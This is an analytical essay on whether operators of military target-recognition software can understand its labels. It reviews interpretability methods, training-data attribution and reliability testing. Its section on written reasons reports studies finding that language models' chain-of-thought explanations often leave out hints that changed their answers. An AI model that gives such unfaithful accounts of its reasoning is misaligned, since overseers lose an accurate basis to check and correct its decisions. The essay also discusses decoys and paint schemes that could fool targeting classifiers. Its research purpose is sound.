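Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that must recognise reptiles will do badly if it can use only the listed concepts and "scales" isn't among them. He argues that some leakage is harmless if training also penalises the errors that remain after all concepts have been corrected, because corrections then still improve the label. He also says that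 with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This is hard to accept for a model that passes on only a yes or no for each concept, since its label follows from the list, however short. His proposal would suit an operator who wants to correct the software, but one who has to give her reasons afterwards would still have only an incomplete list of concepts to cite.

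Even with independent training, a network may not base a concept on the part of the picture it names. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for individual concepts and found that "wing pattern" drew on the whole bird, while the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They concede that heatmap methods may be unsuited to testing this. But the network could have learned to recognise the species first and infer its parts, because Koh and colleagues had assigned the same attributes to all birds of a species in the training data. If engineers marked "cannons" on every training picture of an SA-22, including those under tarpaulins, the screen could show the operator "cannons" when none were visible. Engineers should mark only the parts visible in each picture.

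Prototypes have no names that could mislead the operator, but she may assume that two patches match for the reason she would give. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) saved the training photographs of half the bird species as heavily compressed JPEGs, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The trained ProtoPNets gave high similarity scores to compressed test pictures, but much lower scores to the uncompressed originals, which looked the same to a person. The display paired one bird part with another, so a viewer could not tell from it that compression mattered. If most training pictures of SA-22s came through one drone's video link, a ProtoPNet could show the operator two turrets while matching traces that the link left in the pictures.

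Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, deliberately produced a bird classifier that was 85 per cent accurate even though the stored examples it displayed were parts of cars. People may be slow to suspect such a mismatch. In the HIVE experiments, which covered prototype networks as well as heatmaps, explanations made participants more likely to believe wrong labels.

These findings concern the link between each number on the screen and the word or photograph beside it. The operator can understand only the word or photograph. The findings don't refute Rudin's point that the numbers are the ones the model used.

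### Features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the internal calculations of an ordinary trained network do. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, and circuits, which are groups of features whose connecting weights carry out an identifiable calculation.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced such a circuit in InceptionV1, an image network from Google, to learn how it computes a unit that responds to cars. The unit's strongest connections from the previous layer came from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights in a convolutional network are small grids, so they also show position. Windows raise the car unit's value when they appear in the upper part of its field of view and lower it when they appear at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse.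 The unit therefore detects something like windows above wheels, and one can then ask how the wheel unit works.

This is much closer to what the critics of the demonstrator wanted. An equivalent circuit for the SA-22 might combine a turret above wheels with missile tubes on either side, and the evidence for it would come from the network's weights instead of a guess from outside. Engineers could test it by switching off the wheel unit and checking whether the network began to confuse the SA-22 with the Tunguska.

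But Olah and colleagues also found that, one layer further on, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Many units respond to unrelated things like this, so listing what each unit does is not enough to explain the network's reasoning. Researchers now often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the mixed activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracted 32,000 features this way from DINOv2, an image network from Meta. An operator who spent ten seconds on each feature would need 89 hours to look through them all.

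An operator would not need to understand all of a network's features to follow its label for one truck, since only a small share respond to any picture. But somebody would first have to work out what those features stand for, check that the names fit, and trace their effects on the label. By 2026 researchers could list large numbers of features in large image networks and had explained some circuits in detail. An engineer with weeks to spend on a recurring error can use this work to give operators a short warning, such as "this software can mistake long shadows for missile tubes". An operator with only minutes has time to use the warning but not to study the circuit.

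Software might be able to do the translation instead. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) describes a method for rewriting a network as a decision tree, a series of questions with branches for the answers. Seidel works for the German arm of the tank maker KNDS, and Borghoff teaches at the German armed forces' university in Munich. Their method follows each input through the network's layers, records the activity of the neurons as a path, and merges the paths into one tree. Sheh and Monteath rank decision trees among the most explainable models.

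The obvious difficulty is the number of possible patterns. Ten neurons that are either on or off can form 1,024, and twenty can form more than a million. The reasoning is also harder to follow when the inputs aren't familiar terms. In one of Seidel and Borghoff's illustrations, the inputs are altitude, temperature and humidity, so a path through the network can start from "flat, warm and wet". When the input is a photograph, the path starts from pixels. A decision tree that reproduces the network exactly could therefore be no easier to follow than the network's weights.

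### Written reasons

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. If an operator asked why it labelled a vehicle "SA-22", it could generate an explanation that the vehicle has wheels, a turret with a radar, and two cannons, and that a Tunguska would have tracks. She could read this in five seconds, and the explanation includes the evidence and rules out the most likely alternative in words she already uses.

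The model produces such an answer a word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from the picture, the question and the text so far. This procedure doesn't ensure that the reasons it writes are the ones that determined the label. The model may write the label first and then compose reasons for it. If it writes the reasons first, as in the step-by-step text called a chain of thought, they can influence the label, but so can things that don't appear in the text.

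Researchers test this by planting a clue that changes the answer and then checking whether the written reasons mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic put hints into text-based multiple-choice questions. When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the method to pictures. Even models specialised for reasoning rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image, compared with explicit ones in the text.

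This is a problem for the operator because the faults she needs to hear about come from subtle cues in the image. If the colour of the field pushed the label towards "SA-22", the written reasons would probably still be about the radar and the cannons. Those reasons might be accurate about the vehicle, which would make them more convincing. Balasubramanian and colleagues noticed that some models reasoned their way to the correct answer and then abruptly gave a different one, a useful warning sign that an operator could catch by reading to the end. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may disclose more, but a buyer would have to repeat the test with pictures of vehicles to find out.

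Another option is to classify a written description instead of the picture itself. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program writes a caption of the picture, and a separate text classifier calculates the label from the caption. This is a concept bottleneck with sentences in place of a fixed list of concepts. The researchers tested it on pictures from the 20 classes that the classifier got wrong most often, adding one typical concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on a collection of flower pictures.

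The label clearly depends on the caption, which can't be assumed of an ordinary written rationale. But the researchers knew the right answer when they chose each addition, whereas an operator would have only what she can see. The experiment also doesn't show whether the captions describe the pictures correctly. A caption might mention cannons only because most such trucks have them. The label "SA-22" would then still be calculated from the caption, but the caption would be a false description of the picture. The operator can catch this error if the cannons should be in plain view, but not if a tarpaulin covers that part of the truck.

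### The five tests

The table scores each approach on the five abilities an operator would have if she understood a classification. The scores are for an operator with a few minutes and no training in computer science. The evidence is weakest for spotting a wrong label, because the studies mostly measured models or used a simulated person.

| Approach | Name the evidence | Say why it is not a similar type | Predict failures | Spot a wrong label | Give reasons to others |
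|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts first | Yes, if tests find no leakage | Yes, by comparing the points | Partly: she can switch parts off and see what changes | Promising, but Koh and colleagues only simulated the corrections | Yes, if the system stores the parts and points |
| Stored examples | Partly: she sees the match but not what it rests on | Partly: she can compare the best matches for both types | Partly: the examples show what the software treats as similar | Doubtful, given the HIVE results | Partly: she can show the pairs of pictures |
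| Contrasts and counterfactuals for a black box | Partly: only the attributes that the software varied | Yes, if the software recalculated the label | Partly: for changes like the ones tried | Not shown | To a commander, yes; to an investigator, only as evidence from outside |
| Features and circuits | No, not in minutes | No, not in minutes | Only through warnings from engineers | No | An investigator's experts could use them later |
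| Written reasons | Easy to read, but the real evidence may be missing | Easy to read, with the same defect | No | She can check claims about the vehicle, but not what drove the label | To a commander, as claims to check; to an investigator, no |

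## Would open code and training data make an output understandable?

With access to the inside of the recognition program, the builders of the FCAS demonstrator would have had more explanation methods to choose from. But Hälterlein and Weber wrote in Ethik und Militär that even source code and training data might not make an output fully understandable to soldiers, and that not even experts can follow the workings of neural networks in detail.

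This objection combines several obstacles that Jenna Burrell separated in an influential 2016 article. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises it, a company or state may keep a system secret, most people can't read code, and a model that optimises a vast number of values at once doesn't work the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, calls the last obstacle "cognitive mismatch".

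*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Burrell distinguished the obstacles because they need different remedies. Publishing code and data ends the secrecy but doesn't teach anyone to read code. A course could do that, or the operator's unit could ask someone who already can. The mismatch remains even for the people who wrote the code. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, expects military systems to have all three problems and considers the mismatch the most serious.

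Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that somebody who could in principle understand a network may be unable to examine it in practice, because it has too many weights and connections. They add that if the manufacturer retrains it every few weeks or months, a new version may replace it before anyone has finished a full review.

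### A hundred lines of code

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that a programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the network's layers, a measure of error and a rule for adjusting the weights after each mistake. Lillicrap and Kording teach such code to students, who come to understand it, and a willing operator could presumably learn it too.

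The code would contain nothing about radars or cannons. "SA-22" would appear, if at all, as an entry in a list of labels. If somebody ran the same code on photographs of dogs, it would produce a program that recognises breeds.

The network's weights contain what it has learned about vehicles. ResNet-50, a standard image network and one of those that relied on the grass in the radar pictures, has 25,557,032 weights, according to *resnet50*, a manual page for the widely used programming library PyTorch. Reading them aloud at one a second would take 296 days. To classify a single picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the network performs 4.09 billion operations, each a multiplication and an addition, according to *ResRep* (2020). At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 130 years to do this by hand, and after carrying out every step of the calculation she still wouldn't know why the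 picture got that label.

The size of the calculation is only part of what makes it hard to understand. A supermarket chain's annual takings are the sum of an enormous number of prices, but anyone can understand the total without following the addition, because every price contributes to it in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording therefore ask how far a system can be compressed, meaning whether a short description could do the same job. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. A few rules improve a beginner's play, but they leave out most of what a strong player knows.

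Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to resemble Go, because most of the information it needs comes from a complicated world. For example, balloons may be made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, and no general principle would tell us this. Nor would one tell us that the SA-22 has several camouflage schemes or that, in the United Arab Emirates, it sits on a German-made truck. Researchers have shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 numbers. Lillicrap and Kording stress that even these smaller networks mean nothing to a human reader.

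They wrote this in 2019, before mechanistic interpretability researchers had traced many of the circuits now known. They also allowed that someone might one day find an intermediate language for describing what trained networks do. So far, researchers have explained parts of large image networks, but not a whole one.

Reading a network's weights won't even show how accurate it is. PyTorch supplies two sets of weights for ResNet-50, trained with different recipes. The two networks have the same number of weights and do the same amount of arithmetic per picture, but one classifies 76.1 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly and the other 80.9 per cent. Without the file names, an engineer would tell them apart by running both on some pictures.

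### What the training pictures leave open

If a network's knowledge comes from its training images, the operator might do better to look at those. Viewing the 180,000 radar images used to train one of the networks in Shaya's experiments would take her 250 hours at five seconds each. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this would help, since a person could go through every image and label without understanding them as a whole. A summary would be more practical. It could include how many SA-22s the collection contains, the angles they were imaged from, and whether any of them stand in snow.

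But two networks can learn different things from the same pictures. Training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with the same code and data, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, damaged versions of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

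| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On ordinary pictures the copies were almost equally accurate, so the usual test gave no reason to prefer one over another. On pixelated pictures their accuracy varied about twenty times as much. On ObjectNet their accuracy was again similar, but they often got different pictures right. Any two copies gave different labels to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Many of these disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, because the copies were right only about a quarter of the time. A larger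 network with far more training data did better, but its copies still disagreed on 25 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures and 9 per cent of the ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases where the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally accurate networks training produces. Suppose every training picture of an SA-22 was taken in a summer field and shows both its wheels and its missile tubes. One network may rely on the wheels and another on the tubes, and both will do well on test pictures from the same fields. When deep snow hides the wheels, only the network that relies on the tubes still recognises the vehicle. The operator can't tell from the training pictures which network she has, because both were trained on the same ones.

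Confidence scores can vary in the same way. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues looked at ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. They compared two of them closely and found that, for the camera types in the training data, both networks' scores matched the real frequency of disease about equally well. For a camera type that was not in the data, how well the scores matched differed markedly between the two. If a drone gets a new camera, a score of "83 per cent" could therefore mean different things from two networks trained with the same code and data.

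Training data reveal more when every network trained on them tends to learn the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. Anyone checking the photographs for such shortcuts could see the ink. Because the MSTAR radar pictures are public, researchers could measure how brightly the ZSU-234 stands out from the grass in them. A tester can learn from open data which shortcuts were available to a network, but she has to test the network itself to find out which ones it uses.

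### Tracing a label to photographs

Researchers also try to work out which training examples were responsible for a particular output. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the usual definition of an example's influence:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus z_k))$$

Here $\theta^*(D)$ is the network trained on the collection $D$, $D \setminus z_k$ is the collection without example $z_k$, and $m$ is the quantity being measured, such as the score for "SA-22" on the operator's picture. If the score is 0.83 and would have been 0.79 without a certain photograph in the training data, that photograph's influence is 0.04.

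Measuring this directly for 180,000 pictures would mean training 180,000 further networks. Influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces back to classical statistics, estimate the effect from the finished network instead. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, slightly simplified, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

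where $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the new picture and $L$ is the network's error. The two gradients, $\nabla L$, give the direction in which each picture would change the weights. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. A large positive result means that learning from $z$ helped with $z'$. For ResNet-50, the Hessian is a table with about 650 trillion entries, so in practice researchers approximate it.

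The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that engineers usually stop earlier. In deep networks, the Hessian often has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need the inverse and reports that it performs as well as the best older methods. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), small changes in the training data can also significantly alter the ranking of the examples, particularly in deep networks.

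Chance in training also makes an example's effect harder to measure. If retraining on the same photographs with new random seeds gives scores between 0.75 and 0.90, a difference of 0.04 between two runs means very little. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of results with and without an example. In one demonstration, removing an example changed the average only modestly but made the results vary much more. Ranking photographs by average effect could miss one that keeps retrained networks consistent about trucks under tarpaulins.

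Different methods also produce incompatible rankings, and better approximations won't fully fix this. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough to calculate influences precisely, but the rankings still depended on what the influence was measured on. Ranking training examples by their influence on a label's raw score, or on its lead over the nearest rival, gave significantly different results from the usual ranking by influence on error. The questions "Why SA-22?" and "Why not a Tunguska?" may therefore lead to different photographs, even if both lists are correct.

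To check whether influence functions find the right examples, Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples with high influence were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. In earlier work that they cite, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. These results are for text, and influence functions may work better or worse on pictures of vehicles.

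An operator could hardly look through 500 photographs, and even a correct list of five influential ones wouldn't tell her why they mattered. A picture of another SA-22 might have high influence because of its turret or because of the field it stands in, and she would have the same difficulty with a prototype network. The method is much more useful to an engineer searching for mislabelled training pictures. If it returns ten photographs and two of them show Tunguskas labelled "SA-22", he can see the mistake and correct it, and checking the other eight takes him only a minute.

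### A model with nothing hidden

Replacing the network with a model that anyone could work through on paper would remove the mismatch as well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use such a model. In experiments with 3,800 participants, mostly about apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, people estimated selling prices with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the model's answer. The model used either two or eight features, and both versions gave practically the same predictions.

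In the first experiment, people guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the workings of a two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with hidden workings, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

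The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct these mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartments, so in a later experiment they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the workings practically disappeared. People who could see the workings also corrected the model better when they had made their own estimate before seeing it.

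The same problem could affect classifiers that list a vehicle's parts and add up points for each, because they calculate a label the way the apartment model calculates a price. An operator checking whether the points add up to six may overlook that the vehicle has a turret on an odd chassis. The participants had no special knowledge of apartments, so an operator who has studied air-defence vehicles might still notice the oddity. But being able to predict a model's answers does not by itself make an operator better at noticing the wrong ones.

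### What each person could do with it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observe that a regulator, a data scientist and a manager may each need something different from a model. For military recognition software, the division might look like this:

| | Code | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | change the network and train it again | use any explanation method, including Grad-CAM | correct wrong labels and add missing conditions |
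| Tester | train copies with different seeds and compare them | try the exact network on new pictures | look for possible shortcuts and keep training pictures out of the test |
| Legal reviewer | learn from an expert which information reaches the classifier | have an expert confirm that the tested version is the one in service | ask whether the region's civilian vehicles appear in it |
| Investigator | reconstruct how the pixels led to the percentage on the screen | run the picture again, with and without changes | look for similar vehicles with wrong labels |
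| Operator | very little | nothing | read a summary of what is missing |

The investigator has the strongest claim to the weights. An investigator wants to repeat the exact task the network already performs, and Lillicrap and Kording think weights alone are of little use for anything else. Code and data can't replace the weights, because retraining would generally produce a different network. If the manufacturer overwrites the old weights with each update, nobody can rerun the picture through the program that labelled it.

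The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, calls for transparent and auditable "methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation", but does not include the model's weights. Sullivan objects that this covers the materials used to make a model and not the model itself. Those materials would still be useful, because a reviewer who understood none of the weights could find an important gap in the training data, such as the absence of timber lorries.

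### From the expert to the operator

Some of what experts learn is easy to pass on. The code for ResNet-50, for example, shrinks a picture and then keeps only a square from the middle. A team that fed it whole frames from a widescreen camera would lose more than half of each frame. An expert could tell an operator in one sentence that the software ignores the edges.

An engineer with access to the code could also find out whether the 83 per cent on the demonstrator's 2021 screen already takes account of signals intelligence, which has a separate field on the screen. If the classifier works from the image alone, an intercepted radar emission is independent evidence that the object is an SA-22. Otherwise, an operator who takes the emission as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. The operator would need only the engineer's answer to avoid this mistake.

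But the engineer usually doesn't know the reason for a particular label either. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) recommends fitting explanations to each person's role. In its example of software that reads chest X-rays, patients receive a plain-language explanation and can consult a human expert. The expert can judge the X-ray for them, but the arrangement doesn't show her why the network produced its label. An operator with an SA-22 in view also has no time to consult anyone, so experts have to brief her before the mission.

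Engineers' warnings can also go out of date. They may warn the operator that the software relies on wheels, but the next version may rely on missile tubes, even if the manufacturer changed only the random seed. Engineers would have to recheck every warning after each retraining, perhaps every few weeks.

Sullivan expects armed forces to classify the workings of targeting software at the highest level, and considers this appropriate. An enemy with the weights could test paint schemes on a computer until one brought an SA-22 below the threshold. Keeping the weights from the enemy doesn't prevent an armed force from giving them to its own engineers, testers and lawyers, if its contract with the manufacturer allows it. Outsiders investigating a strike, such as journalists or the relatives of a lorry driver killed in it, would probably have to rely on the force's account of what the software did.

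Secrecy can affect the operator too. She would benefit from a list of the conditions in which the software misses vehicles, though she doesn't need the weights. The enemy would also benefit from this list, which is much easier to use than the 25 million weights. If it includes tarpaulins, for example, the enemy can cover vehicles with them. The more people carry the list, the more likely it is to reach the enemy, so a commander may be tempted to keep it from the operators who need it.

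## Must the operator understand each classification, or is tested reliability enough?

Soldiers rely on plenty of equipment they could not explain. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on an enemy radar's emissions. The crew that launches it has to know when it works and when it goes astray, but hardly anyone expects them to know how its seeker processes the signal. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues for much the same standard for neural networks, including those nobody can fully explain. On this view, an operator who can reliably predict how the software behaves in the conditions around her can use it responsibly without knowing why it behaves that way.

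### Dogs, satnavs and aircraft

Wood does think explanations help engineers train a network and work out why it made a mistake, but he thinks they help much less in the field. An explanation short enough to read in combat leaves out many of the small factors behind a label, and one that included them might require the operator to be a computer scientist as well as a soldier. He also worries that armed forces will treat "explainable" as a box to tick. They might then give the system to anyone with general training, assuming they can read the explanation and step in when it looks wrong.

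Wood would rather have a "handler", someone who trains with one particular system for a long time, as a soldier does with a combat dog. Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means that Buddy thinks there might be food nearby, and another means that he knows there is and wants to reach it before Wood does. Wood could describe the signs to a stranger, but "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. An animal psychologist might know more than Wood about why dogs sniff but still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

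Wood's military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis combat system was fully explainable in principle, and Wood blames overconfidence in the system, a poor display and bad communication. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The case shows that people can make terrible mistakes with a system that engineers understand perfectly well, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless in a system that engineers don't understand.

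Wolfgang Koch, a physicist at Fraunhofer FKIE who worked on the FCAS demonstrator, also compares the software to a dog. In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an Ethics and Armed Forces interview with him and the retired German general Ansgar Rieks, he says a hunter doesn't know exactly what goes on in his dog's soul but knows how to use the dog. Koch says explanation methods can at least turn the black box into a "gray box", and that people have to develop a feeling for the system through training.

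When an interviewer asked Rieks whether the German armed forces would need only computer scientists in future, he replied that people use the satnav in their cars without knowing how it works. He was talking about soldiers' skills, not target labels, but his remark is the reliability argument in its simplest form. On safety, he looks to aviation, where engineers make critical parts extremely unlikely to fail and insurance covers the remaining risk. He is excited by the idea of approving AI in a similar way.

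Wood has two advantages over the drone's operator, though. Buddy is the same dog every morning, whereas a manufacturer may replace the network every few weeks, and the new version may fail on different pictures. The operator would then have to learn almost from scratch when to trust it. Wood also finds out within a minute whether there was any food, and a driver with a bad satnav notices when the road ends, but the operator may never learn whether the truck she confirmed was an SA-22.

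Armed forces could reduce both problems by keeping one version of the network in service for longer and letting operators practise on ranges where the instructors know what every vehicle is. Wood asks for something close to this, ideally with the system and its handler training together. His alternative to explanations would still require a dedicated person for each system, or each small group of linked systems, and a great deal of practice.

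### People misreport their reasons too

Armed forces also rely on people, who can't fully explain their own judgements. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes several experiments on this. In one, people memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked to name a laundry detergent. None of them gave the word pair as a reason. They said they liked the box, or that their mothers used it. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly switched the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time. When they didn't notice, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as liking the woman's earrings.

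A spotter who says that she recognised an SA-22 by its cannons may therefore be wrong about what persuaded her. This seems to support relying on tested reliability, because a commander who trusts an experienced spotter on her record could trust a tested network on the same grounds. But Kovite wants software that can explain itself, because it might give commanders a more accurate account of its reasons than people give of theirs. She uses the satnav as an example. Drivers often overrule it and end up in a traffic jam, and she thinks they would choose better if it explained its directions. Later evidence weakens her case. In Anthropic's tests, language models' explanations usually left out the hints that had changed their answers.

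William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, still sees an important difference between human and machine errors. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he writes that people can identify, understand and learn from a human decision-maker's mistakes, but with AI they may not find out in time, or at all, what went wrong. Kovite's experiments weaken his claim about human mistakes, since a lesson drawn from the spotter's own account may be wrong. Investigators also have one advantage with software, since they can run the picture again if the armed force has kept that version of the network, whereas a spotter who knows the outcome can't judge the picture afresh.

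Kovite's most useful case is that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Petrov decided not to escalate it. He later explained that it made no sense for the United States to launch only five missiles, that the system was new, that the message had passed its verification checks suspiciously fast, and that the ground radars had not corroborated it. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite thinks probably drove the decision more than any of these reasons.

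She may well be right about the cause. But Petrov's reasons were good regardless of what went on in his head, and another officer could have checked them. A commander who asks a spotter why she thinks the truck is an SA-22 wants reasons of this kind. Requiring the software to describe its own calculation faithfully would hold it to a higher standard than the spotter. But the spotter can usually point to some evidence, and the software's output, "SA22 (83%)", includes none.

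### The commander who can't see the basis

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks commanders need that evidence to obey the law. In his Lieber Institute article, he discusses three duties under the law of armed conflict.

The principle of distinction requires combatants to use reasonable judgement to tell military targets from civilians. Sullivan expects software to be most useful for this task, and possibly more accurate than people in general. It is harder to judge whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. American naval guidance tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available, and they can hardly do this if they can't see which facts the model relied on.

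Proportionality requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack. The advantage depends on a changing strategic situation, and Sullivan quotes the German position that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. If software does the weighing anyway, the commander can't see how it does this and loses control of the decision to an unknown degree.

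Precautions include verifying the target. Sullivan writes that this is difficult for a commander who doesn't know what information led to the recommendation and how the software weighed it.

The demonstrator's recognition program assigns a type but doesn't judge proportionality, so the objection about proportionality doesn't apply to it. The objection about verification does, because the operator's side intends to act on the label.

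### How far a test record carries

Boothby asks whether acceptable test results are enough if the system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and might later apply the same logic disastrously. The radar networks' reliance on grass, for example, did no harm as long as the test images had the same grass. So his question is largely about how well a good test record predicts performance in untested conditions.

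A made-up example shows how quickly an accuracy figure can go out of date. Testers film 1,000 vehicles, 950 uncovered and 50 under tarpaulins. The software correctly labels 99 per cent of the uncovered vehicles and 60 per cent of the covered ones, and the testers report an overall accuracy of 97 per cent. The enemy then covers half of its vehicles, and accuracy falls to about 80 per cent even though the software has not changed. The testers should have reported the two figures separately, but they would then also need figures for tarpaulins in snow, tarpaulins at dusk, and so on.

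Each of these figures requires a good many tests. If the software makes no mistakes in $n$ separate trials, the highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ when } n \text{ is large}$$

After 300 trials without an error, testers can rule out error rates above about 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of such a run. Doing the same for ten different conditions takes 3,000 trials. The trials must also be independent, so 300 frames of the same parked truck count for little more than one trial.

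Aviation can keep its reliability figures accurate because investigators examine nearly every airliner crash and usually recover the flight recorder. After an air strike, by contrast, the truck may be a burnt-out wreck on ground that the enemy still holds, and nobody visits the vehicles that the operator rejected. Even if friendly troops later reach five of the vehicles she confirmed and find that all five were SA-22s, the formula above still allows an error rate of 45 per cent. Those five may not be typical either, since troops will have reached the vehicles nearest to them.

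Targeting systems also differ from a pilot's instruments because an enemy can study them and learn to fool them. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure. An enemy who discovers that a certain paint scheme fools the system will put it on every vehicle, so many errors can occur at once. Boothby wants testers to list everything that can make a system go wrong and test for all of it. That is a sensible demand for software faults, but testers can't list tricks that an opponent hasn't invented yet.

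Aviation offers one case that supports trusting the machine. Rieks mentions the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where a human controller's instruction contradicted the aircraft's anti-collision systems. The systems would have prevented the crash, and the lesson in aviation was to follow them. But they work because each aircraft transmits its altitude to the other, and the crew of an SA-22 does not transmit its vehicle type. Rieks doesn't want the machine to make the final decision in combat either, and he cites the airliner that landed on the Hudson in 2009 as a case where the pilot did what the machine would almost certainly have rejected.

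All of this assumes that somebody tests the system and keeps testing it. Wood says he assumes armed forces act in good faith, and he expects them to test thoroughly and to set their software to make fewer false identifications, even if it misses more real targets. On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so monitoring may still be arranged. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February.

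Explanations on the operator's screen probably don't fare much better in new conditions. A heatmap comes from the same network as the label, and that network may be processing snow for the first time. Even if the heatmap shows that the label rests on the background, the label may be right or wrong. Against a decoy, an explanation could even do harm. If the enemy puts up an inflatable SA-22, a classifier that lists parts will report a radar, two cannons and wheels, and the operator will find all of them in the picture. The explanation is faithful to how the classifier reached its label, but it could make the operator more confident that the decoy is real.

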